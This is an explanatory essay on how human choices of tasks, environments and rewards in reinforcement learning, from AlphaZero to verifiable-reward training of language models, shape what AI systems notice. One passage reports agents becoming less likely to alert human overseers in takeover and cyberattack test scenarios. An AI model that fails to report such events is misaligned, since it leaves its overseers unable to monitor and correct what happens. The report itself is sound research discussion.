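# How human choice of tasks, environments and rewards can pass human priorities on to AI systems

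## What would it mean for a machine to inherit human salience without human text?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of the rest of modern AI relies on imitation. A language model, for example, first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, and it picks up human blind spots along with human knowledge. Many researchers have seen learning from scores as a possible way to avoid this dependence, since a program can learn chess from its own wins and losses without ever seeing a game between people.

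People still decide that the program will learn chess. They write the simulator, define success, and choose which exercises come up and how often. Those decisions might pass human priorities on even to a system that has never processed a human sentence. The result would be *inherited salience*, a pattern of attention and neglect in an AI system that comes from the people who made it or from their records. This may be welcome, because most people want AI systems to work on things that people care about. It becomes a worry where human attention is badly placed and the builders hoped the machine would detect what they had missed.

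### Salience, ability, belief and value

A feature or problem is salient when it gets noticed and treated as worth attention. Salience is separate from the ability to deal with the problem once somebody points it out, as a medical case shows. In *Scurvy Still Exists*, Nenninger Leon and Sapkota (2025) describe a woman in the United States who grew weaker over about six months until she depended on others for her daily care. She saw roughly seven specialists, who ordered repeated MRI scans of her brain and spine, two studies of the electrical activity in her muscles and a battery of tests for rheumatic disease, but none of these explained her illness. She had been living on crackers and water. Doctors at a rural hospital asked about her diet, saw her bleeding gums and corkscrew-shaped hairs, and gave her vitamin C, and she improved within days. Any of the earlier specialists could have prescribed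 the same pills, but none had thought of scurvy. *Outbreak of scurvy in Tana River County, Kenya* similarly describes clinicians who did not know the disease and probably ordered needless investigations before a very cheap treatment settled the question.

The specialists presumably had no false beliefs about scurvy either. If asked, they would have agreed that it exists and makes gums bleed, but this knowledge did not come to mind when it would have helped. *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, a philosophy paper, uses the term "salience structure" for the way some pieces of information come to mind more readily than others, and argues that certain prejudices consist only of such a structure, with no explicit attitude behind them. *Salience Perspectives* gives a simpler example, two newspaper articles that contain the same information under different headlines. Their readers could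 learn the same facts and still come away with different ideas of what the story was about.

Value is harder to separate from salience. The specialists wanted their patient to recover, so caring about an end is not enough to make its cause stand out. But in *Salience and what matters*, Archer argues for a tighter link. Archer imagines a normally competent reasoner at a political rally who agrees with the speaker and fails to notice a glaring non sequitur. Other people would hold the listener responsible for that lapse, and Archer thinks they can do so only because what stands out to a person expresses that person's evaluation of what matters in the situation. The rival view, which Archer calls the Minimal Account, is that a thing's salience is only the extent to which it draws attention.

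The minimal view is safer for machines because it doesn't require deciding first whether machines evaluate anything. On that view, a feature is salient to a system to the extent that it affects what the system does or brings up when nobody has pointed to it. Archer's argument still applies to the people who choose the training tasks. If noticing and valuing are closely connected in people, their list of tasks reflects both, and it will be difficult to tell whether they left a problem out because they judged it unimportant or because it never occurred to them.

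### The parts of reinforcement learning

Suppose a grower wants a program to water tomatoes. The program is the *agent* and the greenhouse is its *environment*. An environment can be any game, simulator, program or part of the world that receives a system's actions and returns observations. Every hour the agent gets an *observation*, such as the soil moisture and temperature, and takes an *action*, such as opening a valve for four minutes. At the end of the season it gets a *reward*, a number that here is the weight of ripe tomatoes in kilograms. The *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. Training changes the policy to increase the reward.

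*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) formally defines an environment as a list of seven items: the possible states, the possible actions, the rule for how states change, the reward function, the possible observations, the rule for how states produce observations, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to specify all seven for the greenhouse. If the grower installs a moisture sensor but no camera, the agent can detect aphids only as an unexplained drop in the harvest. If the reward is the harvest's weight, neither flavour nor the level of the stream that feeds the pipes affects it.

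Training usually involves many tasks. The *task distribution* is the collection of tasks together with how often each is drawn. Write pᵢ for the share of draws that go to task i, and Rᵢ(π) for the reward that a policy π can expect on it. Training then looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

J(π) = p₁R₁(π) + p₂R₂(π) + … + pₙRₙ(π)

A task that nobody put on the list has a weight of zero, so training doesn't directly reward doing it well. The policy may still become good at it if the task resembles others on the list. The order of the tasks is the *curriculum*, whether people or a program set it. The grower might start with a single bed in mild weather and introduce heat waves later.

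*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as training in which a system interacts with copies or past versions of itself. These can act as its opponents or set its tasks. In a simulated greenhouse, for example, one copy of a program could water the plants while another controls the weather and scores a point for every plant that wilts. As the watering copy improves, the weather copy has to find harsher droughts, so the training gets harder without anyone writing new exercises. But self-play cannot produce an insect infestation if the simulator contains no insects.

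For language models, the corresponding method is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. Developers had been scoring a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or answer key that marks each answer right or wrong. For example, if the model is asked how much water twelve tomato plants need over nine days at 1.5 litres per plant per day, it earns a fixed reward for answering 162 litres and zero for anything else.

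Li and colleagues describe a common training algorithm in which the model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt's weight is its score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

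*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several fields where answers can be checked automatically: mathematics, using symbolic software or a proof checker; code, using tests; formal logic; factual questions with answers in a database; and games with a winner. There is no such check for whether the grower should be growing tomatoes.

### Two routes into the system

Human priorities could enter an AI system through the text it imitates or through the tasks that people set it. Text is the more familiar route. A *base model*, meaning a language model after its training on text and before any reinforcement learning, has absorbed what people wrote about, how often, and what they left out, but it reproduces human priorities only loosely. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to infer what models treat as salient by having them summarise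 documents at controlled lengths and checking which questions the summaries can still answer. Each model was highly consistent in its choices, and the models largely agreed with one another, but their choices aligned only weakly with what human readers find salient. The models also could not rate the salience of the questions when asked directly, which suggests that asking a system for its priorities is a poor way to measure them.

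In most current AI systems, the influence of human-chosen tasks is hard to separate from that of human text. A language model trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has been shaped by both, so a human-like pattern of attention in it might come from either. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, are useful here because they learned without human text.

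### Salience within a task and between tasks

*Salience within a task* is about which moves, features or strategies a system attends to while working on a problem. *Salience between tasks* is about which problems it treats as worth working on. Munton (2025), in *Priority and prejudice*, holds that salience and attention affect people in both ways, influencing how they gather evidence and which inquiries they undertake.

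A system can abandon human habits within a task and still be bound by the human choice of task. The watering program may find that a long soak before dawn works better than anything the grower has tried, but it will never suggest planting beans. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) recounts how AlphaGo Zero, a self-play program, rediscovered several joseki, the corner sequences that human experts treat as standard, and later in training dropped some of them in favour of new variations. It found the joseki without human games to copy, which suggests that some human patterns of play reflect the game more than the players. Its attention within the game had moved away from human habit, but it never had a choice about which game to learn.

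### The problem problem

Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind recognized early that researchers need many "interesting" environments for learners to adapt to, and that producing them is an engineering task in its own right. They call this the "problem problem". They illustrate it with a solitaire version of Go, played with only black stones on a 19 by 19 grid, in which the aim is to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. A richer environment would allow more learning, but someone has to build it, which is slow work, much like designing video games.

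Their proposed solution was to add other learners. A second player with white stones turns the dull solitaire game into Go, and each player's progress then sets the other a new challenge. They call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*. They leave open whether autocurricula produce enough variety to solve the problem problem. Their own first answer is "Perhaps not", because competition can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with players learning and unlearning the same things.

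The shortage that Leibo and colleagues described in 2019 has since become a commercial problem. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck in improving AI models. Leibo and colleagues treated the shortage as a problem of supply, but their definition includes the word "interesting", and an environment has to be interesting to someone. A program that generated millions of environments would still need a way to tell which ones were interesting.

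### The argument in four premises

The case for inheritance through tasks runs as follows.

1. People choose the tasks, environments and success criteria, even where the system imitates no human text.
2. These choices follow human priorities and not importance as such.
3. The choices shape what the trained system notices and pursues.
4. Automated task generation does not remove the influence of the choices.

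Premise 1 is close to a truism, since every artefact has a maker. It is informative only if the makers had real alternatives that would have led to different systems. Current practice fits the premise well enough. Barber and Denain's interviewees describe companies that build training tasks and sell them to AI developers, mostly for $200 to $2,000 each. A counterexample would be a system whose goals and surroundings nobody selected, or one for which the human choice was so general that it settled nothing of interest about the system. David Silver and Richard Sutton's case for agents that learn from their own experience of the world is the most prominent attempt to describe such a system.

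Premise 2 depends heavily on the idea of "importance as such", which means how much a problem matters whether or not anyone has noticed it. Scurvy, for example, mattered to the patient all along. People who choose training tasks also consider other things, such as whether a machine can mark the answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that RLVR works only where robust verification functions exist, which leaves creative writing and nuanced conversation as open challenges. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI labs "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Evidence that the problems passed over by people who choose tasks are mostly minor would count against the premise. A philosophical objection is that there may be no standard of importance apart from what people care about, in which case the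 contrast the premise draws would disappear.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the easiest to get wrong. A task with zero weight adds nothing to the sum J(π), so training does not directly push a system towards it. The system may still notice such a task, because what it learns from one problem can affect how it handles others. A fair test would train two copies of a system on different task distributions and then compare them twice, once with a neglected problem pointed out and once without. Suppose both copies of the watering program, now with a camera, can identify aphids when asked, but only one reports them unasked. That would be a difference in salience, not ability. It would be evidence against premise 3 if copies with very different training raised the same problems unasked, or if systems trained on a narrow range of tasks regularly found important problems far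 outside it.

An obvious objection to premise 4 is that a machine can write its own exercises, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does with small coding problems. Such a generator would count against the premise if it moved into areas its designers had not marked out and, with no human standard of interest filtering its output, produced problems that people later recognised as important. *AI-GAs* (2019), a proposal for algorithms that generate their own learning environments, discusses the option of rewarding the generator for environments that are neither too easy nor too hard for the learner. It names as a major open question how to constrain the output to environments "we find interesting" or that lead to intelligence useful for real-world problems. Such a constraint would put a human standard back in the system. The paper concedes that an unconstrained generator might produce an intelligence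 that is alien to people, but adds that a truly general one could presumably learn to communicate with them.

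## What did people decide in programs that learned games by playing themselves?

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the hardest case for premise 1, the claim that people choose a system's tasks even when it imitates no human text. DeepMind presented both programs in 2017. Each started from random play and learned without studying any human games. The programs are old by the standards of machine learning, but their makers documented them in detail and listed the knowledge they had built in.

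### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built a neural network that takes in a Go position and returns a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass). It also returns a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who is winning. The network starts with random weights, so its early estimates are useless.

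Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method of looking ahead by simulating many possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. At every step of a simulation, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for that move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. The search therefore returns to moves that have gone well, but also tries rarely explored moves to which the network gives a high probability. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and that estimate goes into the averages for all the moves that led there.

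Suppose the network gives a corner move a probability of 10%, but the search keeps finding that the move leads to good positions and spends 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The search then gives the move a probability of 50%. Training pushes the network's probability towards 50%, so next time the network gives the move a higher probability before the search begins.

The program plays both sides until the game ends and then records the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training changes the network to reduce this quantity (plus a small penalty on large weights) over positions from recent games:

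(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The squared term shrinks as the estimate v gets closer to the actual result. The sum pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's recommendations π. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better targets. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

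In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The resulting program, AlphaZero, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with many features that experts had designed by hand. At Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

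### What the researchers supplied

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list four pieces of knowledge about Go that their program used. It had the complete rules, including the legal moves in each position, and a scoring system called Tromp-Taylor. Its input had the shape of the board. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference to the game.

Their test for including an item was whether someone would have to replace it to teach the program a different game. That is a sensible way to find what is specific to Go, but it leaves out whatever would stay the same, such as the tree search. It also leaves out the decision to play Go in the first place. A fuller inventory of both programs looks like this:

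| What people decided | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Go | Chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each |
| Rules | Supplied in full | Supplied in full |
| Scoring | Tromp-Taylor in training, Chinese rules in matches | The rules of each game, with very long games of chess and shogi counted as draws |
| Board encoding | 17 layers of 19 × 19 numbers | 17 layers for Go, 119 for chess, 362 for shogi |
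| Symmetries | Rotations and reflections of each position | None |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search, 1,600 simulations per move | Monte Carlo tree search, 800 simulations per move in training |
| Reward | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | The same, with 0 for a draw |

The scoring row reflects a real choice by the researchers. Human scoring rules for Go don't give a definite result if play stops before the borders of each territory are settled, and a program that moves at random can stop at any point. So the researchers trained the program under one definition of winning and tested it under another. The reward also ignores the margin of victory, and a reward that counted points would have favoured different play. One of the published self-play games, from about 70 hours into training, ended in a half-point win for White, which earned the same reward as a fifty-point win would have.

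Some of the other decisions seem to have mattered very little. Silver, Hubert and colleagues tried describing chess and shogi moves as one flat list instead of a stack of board-shaped layers, and the final result was almost identical, although training was slightly slower. The choice of game clearly made a real difference to the system, as Premise 1 requires, but the choice of move encoding hardly did.

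### "Without human knowledge"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that the AlphaGo Zero paper claimed too much in its title and in describing the program as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and only the barest algorithm for learning. AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it a tree search, which it never had to learn, and convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over the board. They also gave it the rules and symmetries of Go. Its makers knew the game well, and one of them, Fan Hui, was a former European champion.

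Marcus compares the Go programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games. That system received the pixels on the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules or tree search. He infers that the Go programs owed part of their strength to having these. He assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go unaltered, but he only suspects that DeepMind tried this and failed.

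A large part of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength depended on a search procedure that people had designed. The finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated most probable, without searching. With the search switched on, the program's rating was 5,185. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

The best reply is that DeepMind's claim was narrower than the one Marcus attacks. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero had "no knowledge of the domain beyond basic rules", and they listed what they had supplied. By "human knowledge" they meant knowledge of how to play well, and they gave the program no opening moves, proverbs or expert games. AlphaZero strengthens this reply because it dropped the symmetries and used almost the same settings for three quite different games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book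 on reinforcement learning in games, calls it the first program to be both general and strong, and notes that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even without the symmetries. The two programs also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the symmetries.

Both sides accept that people supplied the game and its rules, which is all that premise 1 requires. They disagree about the learner's internal machinery, which could still affect salience within a task by making some patterns easier to learn than others. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, may be an example. They are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late. This may be partly because each of its pattern detectors covers only a three-by-three patch of points, though the researchers did not test this.

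### How far the play moved away from human habits

Despite this human input, the programs did not just copy how people play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same design to imitate expert games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did (54.3% correct against 49.0%), but the self-taught program beat it within its own first 24 hours of training.

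That 49% agreement is still high for a program that had never processed a human game. AlphaZero also found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often during training. Like the joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, these openings show that resemblance to human play is not enough to prove that a system inherited its attention from people.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They took two versions of the program, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that the search had chosen with lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a "concept", by which they meant a direction v in the network's internal activations that met this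 condition at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the line AlphaZero chose and z⁻ for those along a line it rejected. The concept had to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met the condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight, to keep the concept simple.

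The researchers next tried to teach the concepts to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and this filter removed 97.6% of them. They then tested the remaining concepts for novelty, using activations from 17,184 positions in human games and the same number in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than those from human games, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that were left.

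Four grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and the fourth was rated just below 2700. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 puzzles in each of the three phases, so the smallest gain amounts to one more correct answer and the largest to five. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's lines, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are encouraging evidence that strong players can learn some of the program's ideas, but they do not measure how much the players' chess improved.

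The players' comments on the positions are at least as relevant to salience as their scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away. The pawn's advance leaves a weakness near the enemy king, which later makes it possible to give up the queen for two lesser pieces. The grandmaster chose the natural developing move instead. Grandmasters called some of the program's ideas "something new" and "not natural".

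Schut and colleagues' suggested explanation is that chess players learn principles such as controlling the centre, developing the pieces and bringing the king to safety, and these affect which ideas they consider relevant to a position. AlphaZero never learned these principles, so different features were salient within the same task, and in some positions it put space and active pieces ahead of material or the king's safety. The researchers also saw grandmasters mention AlphaZero's move in their notes during the last phase but play something else because they did not trust it enough.

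It is harder to tell how much AlphaZero has changed the way people play. Sadler and Regan had already identified patterns in AlphaZero's games in their book *Game Changer*, such as a tendency to advance the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues knew of only preliminary research on whether players had adopted such ideas.

### An opponent as a source of problems

Self-play also helps with the shortage of good training problems that Leibo and colleagues described. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, treat a game as a function that takes two agents and evaluates the result. Write φ(A, B) for how well agent A does against agent B. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, so

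φ(A, B) = −φ(B, A)

When B is fixed, A has an ordinary objective, which is to find a way of playing that makes φ(A, B) as large as possible. In this sense, B is a task. Once A has learned to beat B, A becomes the next task, so the learner always has an opponent at about its own level and nobody has to write the problems.

Self-play works best when strength is roughly transitive, meaning that an agent that beats B will usually also beat whatever B beats. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, so learners can keep cycling through the same strategies. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that "get stronger" is no longer a clear objective in such a game, because it is unclear which opponents an agent should get stronger against. They trained a population of agents with different strengths instead. In two resource-allocation games with many such cycles, this produced a stronger set of agents than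 existing methods did.

Self-play replaces the human opponent, and it can even replace the human teacher who decides what a student should practise next, but in all of these cases the game itself stays fixed. For AlphaZero to learn shogi, people had to supply the rules and start a new training run.

### Why chess and Go

Researchers could have picked other games. Marcus mentions *Civilization*, which requires planning under uncertainty; *Diplomacy*, which requires forming coalitions; and charades, which requires acting and guessing what other people have in mind. To master any of these, a program would have had to take quite different things into account.

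Ensmenger (2011) writes in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that computer scientists have called chess the drosophila of AI since the mid-1960s. Drosophila is the common fruit fly, which biologists use in genetics research, expecting their findings to carry over to other species. Ensmenger takes the comparison to mean that chess is accessible, familiar and relatively simple, but that studying it can still produce valid knowledge about more complex systems. According to the notice for a 2010 colloquium on this work at the Philadelphia Area Center for History of Science, computer chess helped define AI's identity and research agenda.

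Chess also had prestige. In slides for a 2011 talk, Ensmenger quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum connects this attitude to a Western philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily, emotional and social intelligence. Chess was also practical, according to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, because tournament players already had numerical ratings that researchers could use to measure their machines.

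Simon's expectation did not hold up well. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but as Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out, such programs could not be adapted to other problems without a lot of human work. Chess had seemed central to intelligence partly because educated people admired one another for playing it well.

Go, which did not come from the West, attracted AI researchers because the methods that had worked for chess failed on it. It also suited the available tools. Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain that a pattern in Go means much the same wherever it appears on the board, which fits the design of convolutional networks, and that every game ends in a simple win or loss. So the choice reflected prestige, difficulty and what researchers could already measure and compute, all of which are different from importance.

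### Games drawn for human eyes

AlphaZero received its positions as grids of numbers, with no pictures of kings or castles. Video games usually contain far more cues that designers put there for people, such as ladders that players expect to climb and spikes that they expect to avoid.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such expectations. They removed various kinds of visual information from a video game and compared how quickly people solved the different versions. Removing some cues raised the time from about 2 minutes to over 20. Very general expectations, such as that objects matter and that things which look alike behave alike, were critical.

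So the game was easy largely because its design matched what people already believed about the world. The experiment does not show that a machine trained on the original version would acquire the same beliefs. A program that starts with no expectations about ladders might learn the altered game just as quickly. But the result complicates the comparison between Atari and Go. The Atari system had less human knowledge built into it than AlphaGo Zero did, but it learned from screens that designers had drawn for human players, and it earned points for whatever those designers had decided to count.

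## Who chooses the tasks with checkable answers, and by what standard?

Unlike Atari games, most useful work does not come with a score. Before a language model can learn to repair software or reconcile accounts by reinforcement learning, somebody has to turn the work into exercises and devise a way to grade them. According to Premise 2, people choose these exercises based on human priorities, not importance as such.

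### What a checkable task consists of

An exercise for RLVR has a prompt, an answer key or test suite, a rule that turns the result into a score, and a weight that sets how often the exercise appears in training. For example, the exercise might be to repair a function that gets leap years wrong. The prompt contains the broken code and a complaint about it. The test suite runs the repaired function on twenty years, including 1900 and 2000. The scoring rule might give 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or it might give the fraction of tests passed. A repair that fails only on 1900 earns 0 under the first rule and 0.95 under the second.

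Marking rules can also reflect taste. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers. One version of the model was supposed to answer briefly, but in an early training run it began to reason aloud. The developers then cut the reward for correct answers that contained many words like "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the model's mathematics answers averaged 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty.

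For a model with policy π, the sum J(π) introduced earlier is an expected mark. With D for the task distribution, x for a task, y for the model's attempt at it and r(x, y) for the mark, it is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)], where x comes from D and y comes from π

The E means an average over many draws. Suppose D is 60% mathematics and 40% coding, and the model gets half of the mathematics tasks and a quarter of the coding tasks right. Then J = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. Raising accuracy in mathematics by ten percentage points would add 0.06 to J, and the same gain in coding would add 0.04. The same gain in drafting contracts would add nothing, because D contains no contracts.

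Training changes the policy π but takes the task distribution D and the reward r as given. Programs can adjust the weights within D. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments, using automated curricula to select environments and tasks. These curricula can favour some of the environments over others but cannot add new ones.

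As training went on in that project, the agents became less likely to alert human overseers in test scenarios involving a takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because such reports were not on the list and nothing in training rewarded them, though their experiments do not isolate the cause.

### Which tasks leave a trace

A task can be in D and still have no effect on the model. The usual algorithm, which compares several attempts at the same task, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives attempt i a weight, or *advantage*, of

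Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the attempt's mark, m is the average mark in the group and s is the standard deviation. The earlier example had two correct attempts out of eight, so m is 0.25. For marks that are all 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The same calculation for other results gives:

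| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among eight attempts gets a large positive weight, so training strongly reinforces whatever the model did differently that time. When all eight attempts get the same mark, the standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so in practice programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation or discard the group.

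The Mellum 2 team used a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each correct one scores about +0.86 and each wrong one about −0.29. Attempts in a group where all succeed or all fail still score zero, and the team discarded those groups.

A task therefore affects the model only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at it. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both results is

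1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

A model that gets a task right 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts, and about 73% in 64. That fits what buyers of training tasks told Barber and Denain. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Developers often apply such filters before training starts. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how to prepare language models for reinforcement learning, began with about 294,000 mathematics prompts, 142,000 coding prompts and 100,000 science prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted each prompt 16 times. The researchers kept the mathematics prompts that it solved exactly once, which left 19,000. The model failed most of the coding and science prompts every time, so the researchers kept any that it solved at least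 once, which left 7,000 coding prompts and 17,000 science prompts. They recognised that other models might solve some of the prompts that this one never did, and they restored some of those in a second version of the mix.

The resources needed to run and mark each attempt can narrow the list further. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, a similar filter left about 4,000 coding tasks, and the developers did not use roughly 10,000 others they had. Each attempt could involve hundreds of steps, and marking it required starting up an isolated computer and running a set of tests.

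None of these filters measures how much a problem matters. If a model never considers diet in any of its attempts to diagnose a patient with scurvy, it will get every attempt wrong and learn nothing from the case. This would happen even if developers had put the case in the training set because they thought it was important.

### Who writes the tasks

Barber and Denain describe several kinds of environment builders. Some are start-ups that specialise in environments. Companies like Mercor and Surge, which used to supply human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI laboratories have their own teams, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Software companies know their own products best, so they also partner with laboratories.

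Building a realistic setting can cost much more than writing a single task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of the workplace messaging program Slack at about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At these prices, buyers have a lot of influence over what gets built. The interviewees expected strong growth in tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One said that work on mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that these tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

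Developers also collect tasks from ongoing work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a system that produces tasks automatically. Employees and outside partners use the company's latest model in their daily work and voluntarily send back records, including records of the model's failures. The system builds imitation software and new exercises from these records. For coding, it also takes projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, if enough users have given them a star. A project becomes an exercise only if a program finds that it can run in isolation and that a machine can verify the result.

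The company made few changes to its training algorithm and attributes nearly all of its improvement to the scale, variety and verifiability of its tasks and environments. It judges tasks by their difficulty and correctness, where correctness means that the problem, the environment and the marking system have no critical flaws. Neither criterion concerns whether anyone needs the problem solved. Many of the tasks come from real work, so people's needs still have some influence, but these are mostly the needs of the company's staff, its partners and the programmers who star code repositories.

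*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another language model, describes how the model's developers generated exercises for a broad range of jobs, using the Standard Occupational Classification, the US government's list of occupations, as a guide. This makes the task set less dependent on programmers' interests, but the people who compiled the list become partly responsible for what the model practises.

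### Two published mixes

Few developers of the most capable models say exactly what they train them on, but developers of some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give more detail. The Mellum 2 developers made two task mixes of about 260,000 prompts each, one for a version that answers directly and one for a version that reasons at length before answering.

| Domain | Direct version | Reasoning version | Typical check |
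|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 22% | 22% | Tests that run the program |
| Mathematics | 23% | 28% | Comparison with a known answer |
| Use of software tools | 14% | 12% | Comparison with the correct end state |
| Following instructions | 19% | 21% | Rules about format that a program can check |
| Reasoning puzzles | 13% | 13% | A separate checker for each type of puzzle |
| Knowledge | 9% | 4% | Multiple-choice answer key |

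The developers say they could use RLVR because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt, although their marking system also uses a language model to grade free-form answers. They kept the share of knowledge questions low because they had found that too much multiple choice made the model worse at following instructions. They describe the model's weakness in general knowledge as a deliberate trade-off in favour of code, which they consider acceptable in a programming assistant. The choice of tasks therefore followed mainly from the intended product, with some adjustments for technical side effects.

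Much of the material came from other people's collections, and most of the mathematics came from datasets published with two earlier models, OLMo 3 and Nemotron. Reusing a dataset takes much less work than building one, so later teams can adopt an earlier team's judgment about what models should practice simply by reusing its exercises.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 85,267 tasks for training agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work in several steps. Of these tasks, 59% involved searching the web, 29% repairing or extending software, and 7% solving problems by running code. The remaining 5%, called "general" tasks, took place in 1,827 environments that another agent had generated. These percentages don't measure how often training used each kind of task, so the actual emphasis could have been different.

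### What the benchmarks cover

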